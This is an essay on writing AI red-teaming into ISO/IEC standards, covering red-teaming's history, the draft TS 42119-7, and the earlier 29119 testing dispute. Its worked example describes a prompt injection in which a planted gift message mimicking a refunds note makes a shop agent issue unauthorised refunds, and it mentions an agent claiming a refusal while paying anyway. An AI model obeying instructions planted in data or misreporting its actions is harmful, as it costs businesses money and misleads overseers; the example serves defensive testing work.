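# Codifying AI red-teaming methodology in formal standards

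## What AI red-teaming is and what a formal standard would fix

AI red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find flaws, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The people who do this are called the red team. With a chatbot, they mostly write prompts that might draw out something the developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making a poison, and record the responses. Developers describe these exercises in the documents they publish with new models, and policymakers point to the exercises as a safeguard.

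Two organisations can truthfully report that they red-teamed a model when they did quite different things. One may have paid online workers to spend half an hour each trying to make it say something offensive. The other may have given biologists several months with a version that lacked its usual safeguards. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen dimensions on which the instructions to red-teamers vary. The instructions range from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some don't define a harmful response, while others set out categories with criteria for each. They conclude that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may share almost none of these properties.

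The statement that a model "was red-teamed" conveys very little on its own. A formal standard, which is a document that the members of a recognised standards body agree by consensus, might make it more informative. Whether a standard can do this without damaging red-teaming depends on what red-teaming is, and people have used the term for several activities.

### From war games to language models

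*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same scheme in military simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union.

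Military use of the term soon covered more than playing the enemy. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes three kinds of red team: surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who criticise the organisation's own plans, and advisers who offer judgement from outside its normal processes. According to the board, an organisation sets up all three to challenge itself. This work can be very different from a test procedure. In one of the board's examples, a missile defence programme gave small groups of young officers and civilian engineers a problem and access to commercial electronics and standard machine tools, but no classified information. They designed countermeasures to American defences, often built them, and in several cases saw them demonstrated in flight.

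Computer security borrowed the idea early. According to The CyberWire, a security news outlet, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an operating system that preceded Unix, and his 1972 report described a method for breaking into such systems. Majumdar and colleagues recount that the National Security Agency was using red teams on classified systems by the 1980s. WTOP (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted a very large public exercise on language models, and a US executive order had defined AI red-teaming as a form of structured testing.

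AI red-teaming is easily confused with neighbouring practices such as penetration testing and auditing. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a computer system and report the flaws they find. A red team starts from an adversary with specific aims and means, and looks for weaknesses that adversary could exploit. The boundary between the two is loose, and Anderson's tiger teams belong to the history of both. An audit checks an organisation against stated criteria. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

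A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of items and produces a score, whereas a human red-teamer usually designs each attempt based on the last. But a program can now run thousands of attacks on a model and compute an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes, such automated methods blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking, and people now use the term "red-teaming" very broadly. Anyone drafting a standard has to decide which of these activities it covers.

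### Where practice diverged

The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues gives the fullest picture of how loosely developers and researchers used the term "AI red-teaming" in its first years. They examined six published exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with 104 research papers and the public comments NIST received when it asked for advice on red-teaming.

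The exercises differed in their threat model, which defines the risk or adversary a test is about. Some targeted a specific risk, such as threats to national security, but more had a broad target, such as "harmful" behaviour in general. A broad target is meant to encourage testers to explore many risks, but some testers with little time kept returning to one area because harmful answers were easy to get there. The research papers also differed on the attacker, with some assuming a person who can only type prompts and others assuming someone who can poison the model's training data.

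The object under test also varied. Some experts received models without safety guardrails, while others worked through the ordinary interface. In comments to NIST, OpenAI, Mozilla and others wanted a model to be treated separately from the system around it, which includes the data infrastructure and the user interface. Results for one may not hold for the other. OpenAI explained that it would red-team ChatGPT again after a change to the product's interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

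The teams in the six exercises consisted of selected experts, of crowdworkers and conference visitors, or of other language models. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. The follow-up was just as uneven. Specific examples of harmful output were published for only three of the six exercises, though the full set of 38,961 attacks was released for one. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and no developer decided against release. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for an outsider to judge whether they had worked.

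Such a review relies on what companies chose to disclose, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't distinguish a firm that tests thoroughly but publishes little from one that tests little. The companies' reporting certainly diverged, and the underlying work likely diverged as much. Still, companies with long experience complained of the same confusion. Google told NIST that people often use "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, and called this confusing and potentially counter-productive. But there was no agreement on who should test. Google wanted outside red teams only where necessary and technically feasible, while civil society groups such as Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety pressed for independent testers or for people who resemble the system's users.

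Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming is valuable, but that offering it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, such as which version is being tested, how much risk is acceptable, who is on the team and who will see the report. They intended the questions to start a discussion and did not prescribe answers.

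### A narrower practice than the name suggests

Majumdar and colleagues argue instead that AI red teams, despite their variety, share a narrow focus on flaws in single models, whereas red-teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone had committed to it. They propose micro-level red-teaming, which attacks the model, and macro-level red-teaming, which covers the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

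The historical half of this argument is weaker than the practical half. Attacks on finished computer systems have counted as red-teaming for decades, and the Defense Science Board lists them under surrogate adversaries. Model testing therefore continues an old branch of red-teaming, although it has crowded out the others. On the practical side, a team that sees only the model cannot find a fault in how a product connects that model to customers' records, however good the team's prompts are.

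Some of this has since changed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of developers' documentation, found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covered system-level protections and red-teaming by several outside organisations. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 covered the risks of agents, AI systems that act through tools over several steps. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) called for red-teaming specifications that match the expected adversary, from persistent non-state groups to highly resourced states, and for teams with skills in both conventional and AI security.

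These developments widen the target from the model to the system. They do much less to extend red-teaming to the early stages, where a red team would question the project itself. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still describes current work as covering narrow slices of risk that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. A standard could correct this narrow coverage or make it permanent.

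### How an ISO/IEC document comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through committees of national standards bodies. The bodies that take an active part in a committee and vote are called its participating members. The current edition of the ISO and IEC procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026) describes how a document becomes a full International Standard.

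| Stage | Document | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | A ballot, normally of 12 weeks; two-thirds of the participating members voting, with at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) nominating experts |
| Preparation | Working draft | Consensus in a working group of experts |
| Committee | Committee draft | Comments from national bodies over 8 to 16 weeks, until the chair judges that there is consensus |
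| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | A 12-week vote of all national bodies; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | A six-week vote with the same thresholds and no further technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors and release within six weeks |

According to ISO, the experts who write the working draft act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates, and countries give their views afterwards. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. A project lapses if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though an International Standard project can get one extension of up to a year. Three years is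 a long time in this field. The exercises in the 2024 review tested mainly chatbots and language models, and the 2026 review already covers attacks on deployed agents.

The ISO/IEC draft on red-teaming is a Technical Specification, which is meant for subjects still under development and has a shorter approval process than a full International Standard. It needs a working draft and then one eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting. The committee stage is optional and there is no enquiry stage. Competing specifications may coexist if none conflicts with an existing International Standard. The first review is due within five years, as for a full standard, but the committee may choose an earlier date.

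The verbs in a standard determine which of its clauses are binding. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the drafters think particularly suitable without excluding other options. For example, if a standard said "the red team shall record every prompt it sends", a team that kept no record could not claim to conform. A team with only English speakers could still conform if the standard said "the red team should include a speaker of each language the product supports". Requirements must also be objectively verifiable, and the rules ban subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which would presumably rule out "a sufficiently skilled red team" as well.

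According to the drafting rules, a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but legislation or a contract can impose one by referring to it. A bank might buy a chatbot only from suppliers who conform to the standard, and a legislature might write the same condition into law. Certification works less directly. An outside body checks the requirements and issues a certificate, and customers begin to ask for it. International Standards also have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. In each case the requirements matter most, so the choice between "shall" and "should" determines what an organisation must do before it may say that it has red-teamed.

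### What a standard could fix, and what it might lose

A red-teaming standard could fix four things. The first is terminology. Google's complaint that "red-teaming" is a catch-all term cannot be resolved while the term covers a crowdworker's half-hour session, an automated benchmark and a simulated intrusion. The second is the scope of an exercise. A standard could require the organisation to state its threat model, what it tested and which risks it left out, but would not have to prescribe the same scope for everyone.

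Competence is harder to define in a standard. The Defense Science Board thought staffing a red team calls for unusual care, since many very talented people lack the temperament or motivation for it, and it singled out imagination as a desirable quality. An assessor can verify years of experience and knowledge of a field, but imagination is hard or impossible to verify.

Concrete proposals for reporting already exist. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues proposed that reports cover at least the resources consumed, success against goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. Their 2026 paper adds the instructions given to the red team because, they argue, nobody can interpret the results without them.

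Some writers welcome the prospect that formal standards will change the character of red-teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says NIST's risk framework turns it from "clever hacking" into a governed measurement discipline, with a trail from test to repair to policy. The objection is that organisations set up red teams to find problems they did not think to ask about, and a procedure can only list what its drafters thought of. *Keep telling yourself*, a Sandia National Laboratories news release about the laboratory's computer-security red team, says private firms run the equivalent of standard test programs, while Sandia's team looks for ways to use a system that its designers never intended. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

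Military experience gives the worry some support. Millennium Challenge, a large American war experiment in 2002, was supposed to allow the opposing force, its red team, some free play. After hearing the concerns of that force's commander, the Defense Science Board judged that the event was more a demonstration than an experiment and that its orchestration "precluded free play". The board also argued that an organisation's culture matters far more to effective red-teaming than attempts to institutionalise it.

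The drafting rules may have the same effect. They favour requirements about performance over requirements about method, so a standard for tables would specify the load a table must bear, not how many legs it has. But nobody knows how many flaws an AI system contains, so when a red team finds nothing, an assessor cannot tell from the result whether the system is sound or the team searched badly. The assessor has to verify the method instead, by checking hours worked, categories covered and records kept. An organisation that wants a certificate and has a fixed budget will spend on those first. The standard would not forbid its testers from following up an odd result outside the plan, but they would have no time left to do it.

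## The ISO/IEC draft specification on red-teaming

ISO and IEC are writing a specification on AI red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, which is Part 7 of a series on testing AI systems. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research institute in South Korea, proposed the specification, and Jonghong Jeon, a principal researcher there, is the editor. According to ETRI, work began in March 2025 and the target for completion is December 2027.

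*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that the project belongs to a joint working group of two ISO/IEC subcommittees, one for AI and one for software and systems engineering. The software subcommittee is responsible for ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of software-testing standards that many professional testers opposed. The joint group spent five years adapting that series to AI before Part 2 of the new series, an overview of testing AI systems, came out in November 2025. ETRI describes Part 2 as the basis for the parts that follow. The drafters of the red-teaming document therefore have to fit red-teaming into an existing account of what testing is.

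The project's progress is hard to follow from outside. It entered the work programme as an approved work item on 15 April 2025, and DIN still listed it as one in late August 2026. It is also missing from ISO's (2026) bulletin listing of committee drafts registered in July. However, a project at this stage may already have a working draft. ISO lists Part 8 of the series at the same stage and notes that a working group has prepared a draft.

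The draft of Part 7 is not public. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from an account Jeon gave in June 2026. That was eighteen months before the target date, so the text may still change substantially.

Industry is involved in the work. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reported in August 2025 that ETRI had formed a consortium with Naver, Upstage, KT, LG AI Research and other firms, several of which build language models. ETRI was also developing a red-teaming method for digital medical products with Asan Medical Center, a hospital in Seoul. Firms with products to test have an interest in an easy standard, but they also know what the testing involves, and a committee without them would probably write a standard that nobody could follow.

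### Guidance for every kind of AI system

The registered scope is public. In the version on ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of the Serbian standards institute, it promises "technology-agnostic guidance" on five matters:

- terms and definitions for red-teaming AI
- risks, objectives and attack vectors, and when red-teaming is applicable
- methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, in line with the 29119 processes "as appropriate"
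- procedures for documenting and reporting findings
- recommendations for fitting red-teaming into the life cycle of a system

The document is supposed to apply to all types of AI systems, including programs that read X-rays, score loan applications, or chat with users. Attacks on these systems have little in common. Someone might fool the X-ray reader by altering a few pixels, the loan scorer by misstating an income, and the chatbot by talking to it for an hour. Advice that holds for all three has to be rather general, such as to work out who might attack the system and how.

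The scope of Part 7 mentions guidance and recommendations but no requirements, whereas ISO (2025) describes Part 2 as providing "requirements and guidance". If the final text of Part 7 keeps to that scope, it will consist of "should" clauses, and companies could not be certified against it. The scope may change before publication, and ETRI seems to want the standard to do more than the present wording allows. Lee Seungyun, who directs ETRI's standards research, told Asia Business Daily that the red-teaming standard would help provide common criteria for evaluating AI safety worldwide. If systems are to pass or fail those criteria, there will have to be requirements in Part 7 or another document.

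The scope lists terminology first, and even the phrase "AI red team" is ambiguous. It can mean people who attack an AI system or an AI system that does the attacking, and exercises now often involve both. ETRI describes red-team testing of AI as exploratory and aggressive, with testers trying different attacks and pushing a system to its limits to identify vulnerabilities, harmful or biased results and security problems. That covers much more than a simulated intruder would look for, since a biased answer to an ordinary question counts as a finding even though nobody attacked the system. The drafters must also align this exploratory activity with a series of test processes.

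### Fitting red-teaming to a software-testing process

Part 2 of the software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, sets out those processes. One applies to the whole organisation, three cover managing a testing project, and four cover the tests themselves. Most have a fairly obvious counterpart in red-teaming.

| Process in 29119-2 | In ordinary software testing | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational test process | Test policy and practices for the whole organisation | Rules on when a system needs a red team and who authorises one |
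| Test strategy and planning | Risks, approach, staff and schedule | Risk scenarios, threat model, team and rules of engagement |
| Test monitoring and control | Checking progress and changing the plan | Moving people to a promising lead, or stopping a dangerous attempt |
| Test design and implementation | Items to cover, test cases and procedures | Attack scenarios and opening attempts |
| Test environment and data management | A working set-up with suitable data | A safe copy of the system, with accounts, tools and logs |
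| Test execution | Running the cases and comparing results with expectations | Attacking, with each attempt building on the last |
| Test incident reporting | Describing each failure | Describing each successful attack so that others can repeat it |
| Test completion | Archiving, cleaning up and a final report | Final report, removal of planted data, and attacks kept for retesting |

The management rows raise few difficulties, since any serious exercise needs a plan, permission and a report, and skipping these tends to cause problems later.

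Design and execution fit less well. In conventional testing, a tester can write down a test case's input and expected result before the test begins. A red-teamer often can't write the next attempt without learning from how the last one failed. The 29119 series doesn't forbid this, since it recognises exploratory testing and the processes in 29119-2 can repeat and overlap. A team could treat each attempt as a very short cycle of design and execution. But paperwork that makes sense for a test case written days before it is run becomes a burden when a tester designs forty in an afternoon. The words "as appropriate" in the scope presumably allow the drafters to reduce that paperwork.

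### A customer-service agent, from plan to report

An online shoe shop might have a customer-service agent that runs on a language model from an outside supplier. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds of up to €100 without asking a human.

The shop first decides what it is worried about. One risk scenario is that the agent pays refunds to people who are owed nothing, and another is that it gives one customer's address to someone else. An attack scenario adds an adversary and a method of attack. For instance, a fraudster with one genuine order and no technical skill might keep insisting that the parcel never arrived. The shop and the red team also agree on rules of engagement. The testers will use invented customers and no real money, stop if a real customer's record appears, and tell a named manager about anything serious the same day.

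A specification can require all of this in writing, and a template helps because people forget to agree on a stopping rule. But the quality of the scenarios depends on who writes them, and a form can look complete even when its scenarios are vague. Someone who has worked in a returns department will know that people send back the box with an old pair of shoes inside, while someone without that experience will just write "fraudulent refund request".

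Next the team prepares its opening attacks. It might list four routes into the agent (the chat window, order notes, uploaded photographs and emails) and three harms (undue refunds, leaked data and altered orders), then commit to at least one serious attempt at each of the twelve combinations. The resulting grid gives the team a way to measure coverage. The specification can require such a grid and a report of any combinations the team didn't try. But if the agent also reads product reviews and nobody on the team thought of that, the grid will show full coverage even though the team never tested the reviews as a route.

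The team then builds a copy of the shop to attack, with made-up orders and a payment service that logs refunds without paying them. The logs have to include the agent's actions as well as its words, because an agent can tell a customer that it has refused a refund and issue one anyway. A specification can require these logs, along with a record of the model version and the instructions the shop gave it, but whether the copy resembles the real shop closely enough is a matter of judgement. If the real payment service blocks a second refund on the same order and the copy does not, the team will report a flaw that customers could never exploit. A copy that blocks refunds the real service allows would hide a real flaw.

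On the second day of testing, a tester asks the agent to confirm a delivery and notices that its answer repeats the gift message she typed with the order, so the agent evidently reads that field. She places another order with a gift message that looks like a note from the refunds department approving a refund without a return, but the agent ignores it. She then rewrites the note in the shop's own phrasing, which the agent had quoted to her earlier. When she asks an innocent question about the order, the agent refunds €80.

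No test case from the planning stage contained this attack. The specification can require the team to log every attempt and keep some hours free for unplanned leads, and it can allow a supervisor to change the plan halfway through, but these measures can't ensure that someone notices a repeated gift message.

The tester now repeats the same attack twenty times, each in a fresh conversation, and gets the money four times. An incident template can require the exact text, the model version, the number of tries, the possible loss and the cause, but working out the cause takes some thought. If she writes that gift messages can trigger refunds, the shop will filter gift messages, but if she writes that the agent treats any text in an order record as an instruction, it will look at delivery notes as well.

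At the end, the team reports what it found and what it didn't try, deletes the planted orders, and saves the successful attacks for later. The shop fixes the problems and the team tests again. Because the scope includes the system's life cycle, the specification could also recommend a new round of testing whenever the supplier changes the model. It is easy to prescribe repeating the old attack, but a good tester will also try what a fraudster would try next once that attack stopped working, which takes the same skill as finding the original attack.

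### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether a result is a failure. For payroll software, it can be a table of salaries and the correct tax on each, so any other figure is a fault. Some failures in the shoe shop example are just as clear, such as the agent giving a stranger someone else's address.

Refunds are harder to judge. Suppose the shop lets its staff make small goodwill payments, and the agent pays €30 to a tester who tells it a false story about a ruined wedding. A kind human clerk might have done the same. Whether this is a flaw depends on how generous the shop wants to be with people whose stories it can't check, and the shop may never have decided that. Banning goodwill payments would give the red team an exact oracle, but the shop would be changing how it treats customers to make a test easier to score.

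Another difficulty is that red teams look for harms nobody has listed. For example, the agent might coach a customer on how to word a complaint to get more money. This breaks no written rule, and the shop only realises that it objects when someone reads the transcript. The team has then settled the oracle, the criterion for passing or failing the test, after seeing the result. An assessor will suspect the team of changing the criterion to fit the result, though finding unlisted harms is a large part of what the shop is paying for.

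In the Singaporean proposal for Part 8 of the series, listed by the British standards body BSI as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, benchmarking implies a target or criteria fixed in advance, "by contrast to red teaming". If that is right, a specification that required complete criteria for judging results before testing would turn red-teaming into benchmarking. It seems workable to require instead that the team write down its criteria for the harms it already knows about. For any other failure, the team would record who judged it a failure and on what grounds.

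### Identifying flaws or measuring them

Jeon reported in June 2026 that the drafters had not decided whether red-teaming should only identify weaknesses or also measure them. The word "testing" is ambiguous on this point, particularly because NIST defines it more narrowly. ETRI's description of red-team testing and the proposal for Part 8 both mention identifying vulnerabilities.

The case for measurement is that people can't judge how much to worry from a list of flaws alone. The shop wants to know whether attacks on the agent succeed once in five attempts or once in five thousand, and whether the repair worked. A buyer comparing two agents wants figures for both.

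A red team's attempts are nothing like a random sample. Testers who find a weak spot keep attacking it, so the success rate depends as much on the tester as on the agent. It also depends on whether the team counts goals or attempts. If the team at the shoe shop pursued five attack goals and achieved two, and nine of its 300 attempts succeeded, its attack success rate would be 40% by goals and 3% by attempts. Both figures are correct, but a company has an incentive to advertise the lower one.

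Measurement makes more sense after the discovery, when the team has one particular attack and can repeat it under fixed conditions. Even then, the numbers are weaker than they look. Four successes in twenty tries suggest a rate of 20%, but with so few tries the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 8% and 42%. If the shop repairs the agent and the attack then fails twenty times out of twenty, the true rate could still be as high as 14% or so. (These figures assume 95% confidence and independent attempts.)

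A team that claims only to identify flaws must also decide how many times to repeat an attempt before giving up on it. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has only a one-in-three chance of seeing it work, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 tries. A specification that calls for reporting the number of repetitions would therefore help both sides of the dispute. It would not make it possible to combine the findings into a score for the whole system, and the drafters would do well to say so in the text.

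### The model or the system

According to Jeon, it was also still undecided whether the test would target the model, the system around it, or both. The registered scope refers throughout to AI systems, which seems to favour the system. But Part 2 already includes what ETRI calls model testing, which tests the trained model itself, so the series can cover either.

Whether testers assess the system or the model can reverse a result. If a tester persuades the shoe shop's agent to request a €900 refund, and the payment service rejects it because of the €100 limit, the safeguards pass a test of the system, but the model fails its own test because it should have refused to make the request.

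Anyone who cares about the shop's money will prefer to test the system, because that is where the loss would occur. But the same model may serve a thousand other shops, some without a limit in their payment service, and their owners would want to know what it tried to do. The supplier can test the model but can't see each shop's refund rules, and a shop usually can't look inside the model. The obvious answer is to test both and report the results separately. This costs more and requires logs of what the model attempted as well as what the system allowed. A small shop using a large supplier's agent may also need cooperation that the supplier has no reason to offer.

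OpenAI and Mozilla had asked NIST to distinguish between the model and the system, and the shoe shop example shows why a report that merges them is of little use. At a minimum, the specification could require reports to identify, for every finding, whether the model or the system failed.

### How Part 8 would use Part 7

Part 8 concerns the quality of generative AI systems that take text and return text. Singapore proposed it, and SmartCitiesWorld reports that the AI subcommittee discussed it at a plenary meeting there in April 2026. According to BSI's listing, Part 8 includes red-teaming among its methods and builds on Part 7, which is unfinished. Its scope mentions requirements, unlike that of Part 7. If the series includes any binding clauses on red-teaming, they may well be in Part 8.

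The ISO/IEC proposal limits red-teaming to safety testing with prompts and leaves out wider penetration testing. It also excludes data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly red-team with prompts today. This is a sensible way to keep the project manageable, but it bases the choice of what to test on current practice. The narrower scope is also easy to miss. SmartCitiesWorld, for example, described red-teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, which is close to the penetration testing the proposal excludes.

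The shoe shop's agent would fit only partly under Part 8. It converses in text, and the gift message was a kind of prompt, but the shop lost money through the refund, which was not text.

The proposal promises consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results, but it explicitly excludes quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. There are good reasons to leave these out, since any number would suit some systems and not others, and many companies would treat the minimum as the target. But if two teams follow the same qualitative instructions, one with 20 tries per attack and the other with 150, their results will not be comparable when the attacks work 2% of the time. Unless the teams at least report how many tries they made, readers could not tell why the results differ.

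### How detail accumulates

Jeon also publishes a guideline for AI red-teaming on his GitHub site. This guideline is separate from the ISO text. It shows how such a document grows, but nothing in it indicates what the joint working group will accept.

A February 2026 revision expanded the guideline from 51 activities to 83, spread over six stages. Planning has 17 and design has 19, so a team that did everything in order would complete 36 activities before attacking anything. The additions include rules of engagement, protection for testers who have to read disturbing material, checks on whether an AI system can copy itself, a library of attack signatures, and tests of systems that control physical devices. Each is hard to object to because it addresses a real risk or fills a gap that someone noticed in another framework. The guideline offers three tiers of scope, so smaller projects would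 not need all 83 activities.

The guideline's score for conformity with the 29119 series, based on 63 checklist items, rose from 33% to 84% as the missing items were added. The gain came entirely from editing the document and did not require finding a flaw in an AI system.

The guideline also requires authors and practitioners who need a term it does not define to submit a request, wait for a review against ISO terminology, and use the term only after approval. This is reasonable for people drafting a standard, since loose wording causes much of the confusion over red-teaming. But it would be odd to require this of a tester who has just seen an agent follow instructions in a gift message and wants to record the behavior, which has no approved name.

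## The earlier dispute over standardising exploratory software testing

In 2014, a dispute broke out among software testers over ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of standards that many of them expected to turn skilled work into paperwork. Parts 1 to 3, on concepts, processes and documentation, had come out the year before. The drafters of the red-teaming specification now have to follow the same series. The fiercest opponents in 2014 practised exploratory testing, in which a tester designs each test based on what the last one showed. In scripted testing, the tester runs prewritten test cases, each with an expected result.

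### The talk and the petition

In August 2014 James Christie, a testing consultant, attacked the standard as rent-seeking in a talk at CAST, the yearly conference of the Association for Software Testing. Rent-seeking means making money by shaping the rules of a market without adding anything customers want. Michael Bolton, another consultant, said on his site DevelopSense that if a few consultancies wrote a long, complicated standard that people had to pay to read, and then sold advice on complying with it, outsiders could reasonably suspect their motives.

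The International Society for Software Testing started a petition, "Stop 29119", which drew more than a thousand signatures. Most people in the debate, including those who signed, didn't know what the standard contained. TechWell's *ISO 29119* (2014), written by a reviewer who had obtained the published parts, reports that each part cost about $200 and that the copyright terms forbade sharing them.

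Many of the leading critics belonged to the context-driven school, which holds that no testing practice is best for every project. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) described the response from testers as largely negative and gave the exclusion of context-driven approaches as one reason. Cem Kaner, who helped to coin the term "exploratory testing", warned in Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* that if people came to accept 29119 as a description of good professional practice, context-driven testing would become an example of what not to do. He doubted that the petition would achieve much but still asked people to sign it.

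### Consensus among whom

In *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, James Bach (2014) recalled a management class in which the rest of his group tired of arguing with him and declared a consensus without him. He thought the ISO 29119 working group had also declared a consensus without context-driven testers. He wrote that the group must have known their views, because they spoke at all the main conferences and he had debated its convenor, Stuart Reid, on stage more than once. In a comment under the post, Christie argued that the working group could meet ISO's own definition of consensus only by treating its opponents as unimportant.

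Andrew Banks, who sat on the British panel that sent comments to the working group, replied in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that the objectors would do better to work through their national standards bodies. Bolton had pointed out on DevelopSense that a seat on the international group meant six days of unpaid work twice a year, with no travel expenses, in places such as Seoul, Hyderabad and Wellington. That is a real barrier for an independent tester, but it doesn't fully answer Banks's point, because a national panel meets closer to home.

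Bach did not want a seat on the committee. He wrote that his school would never agree to a standard built on templates, that ISO feared it would never finish if it let them in, and that the craft was not ready for standards. A consensus procedure can do little for people who oppose having a standard at all. *Book burners threaten old new testing standard*, in the trade magazine Professional Tester, made this point more rudely, although its writer also suspected that too many committees had "badly mauled" the draft.

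The critics had a stronger case against the claims made for the series. According to ISO (2013), the series was meant to define "an internationally-agreed set of standards" that any organisation could use for any form of software testing, but a large and well-known group of testers did not agree with the standards.

### Paperwork, and a poor definition of exploration

The second complaint was that the series dealt with documents more than with testing. *Signing the ISO 29119 Petition and the Tester's Manifesto* (2014) raised no objection to a testing standard as such, but said this one only standardised documentation and things called "testing processes". One of Bach's readers recalled writing a test plan from an older IEEE template because a course had told her to. The customer had asked for the plan but ignored it and wanted help with the actual testing.

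*ISO 29119 Questions* (2014) is more useful than most of the polemics because its author had read Parts 1 to 3 and a draft of Part 4. According to the critic, Part 2 described exploratory testing as spontaneous and unscripted. But the critic had prepared exploratory tests carefully, and thought they might even include scripts. The tests were exploratory because each result guided the next step. The difference matters in a standard because a manager who believes that exploration is spontaneous will not expect testers to prepare or keep records.

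Part 1 said that scripts make tests more repeatable, but the critic had watched people working from a script add some steps and skip others. Part 1 also claimed, with no evidence, that organisations lacking formal test policies typically test less effectively. Bach had argued more generally that the burden of proof is on those who say a craft can be standardised, not on its practitioners.

### Reid's answer

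Stuart Reid (2013), in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, had answered part of this before the petition existed. He pointed out that standards are compulsory only if somebody mandates them. A company could claim full conformance with 29119, or tailored conformance, which means adopting only the parts that suit it. He intended the series for small organisations as well as large ones.

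Tailored conformance meets much of the objection in principle, because a team of exploratory testers could adopt the planning and reporting processes from Part 2 and leave the rest. But readers learn very little from a claim of tailored conformance. *ISO 29119 Questions* describes a hypothetical company that makes this claim while following no part of the process model.

Bolton, writing on DevelopSense, nevertheless expected lawyers and auditors to ask testers why they had not followed an internationally agreed standard, and he wanted a record of opposition that testers could cite. Another of Bach's readers had worked for customers who insisted on compliance with standards they had never read. Such customers will probably ask for full conformance because it sounds better than tailored conformance.

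Reid replied to the petition on 8 September 2014. He answered the charge that big business drove the work by saying that the seven editors came from a government department, a charity, two small testing consultancies, a mid-size one and a university, and that one was semi-retired. He also denied any link with the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) certification scheme, which many context-driven testers disliked.

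Bolton checked these statements and published his findings on DevelopSense. Until about five days before the reply, the working group's website had listed the editor at the charity under Mindtree, a company that sold consulting on 29119. Reid had not counted himself, although he was chief technology officer of a firm that offered to help companies adopt the standard. He was also a past president of the ISTQB, and one of the editors, Anne Mette Hass, had written that the series was based on the ISTQB's syllabuses.

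Reid's account left out connections that a reader would want to know about. Those connections do not make the text of the standard wrong, and most people who know enough to write a testing standard sell testing.

He seems to have moved on to AI. In November 2025, Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* included a photograph of Jonghong Jeon, now the editor of the red-teaming draft, with a co-editor and chair. The caption named the second man as "Dr. Stuart Reed", almost certainly a misspelling of Reid. They were presenting Part 2 of the AI-testing series, on which the red-teaming draft builds.

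### What became of the series

The petition did not stop the series. In September 2018 the standards working party of BCS, the British computing society, reported that five parts had been published and that work on others continued, including one on performance testing and a report on testing games. ISO withdrew the 2013 edition of Part 1 only because a new edition replaced it in January 2022, and IEEE (2022) lists the new edition as active.

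In a proposal to revise Part 2, which BSI published for comment, the drafters wrote that many organisations had adopted Part 2, that industry now used it widely, and that national bodies had voted to keep it. In a similar proposal for Part 4, also listed by BSI, the drafters mention a "simplified" version of the process for designing and running tests. Perhaps they had come to think the original too elaborate.

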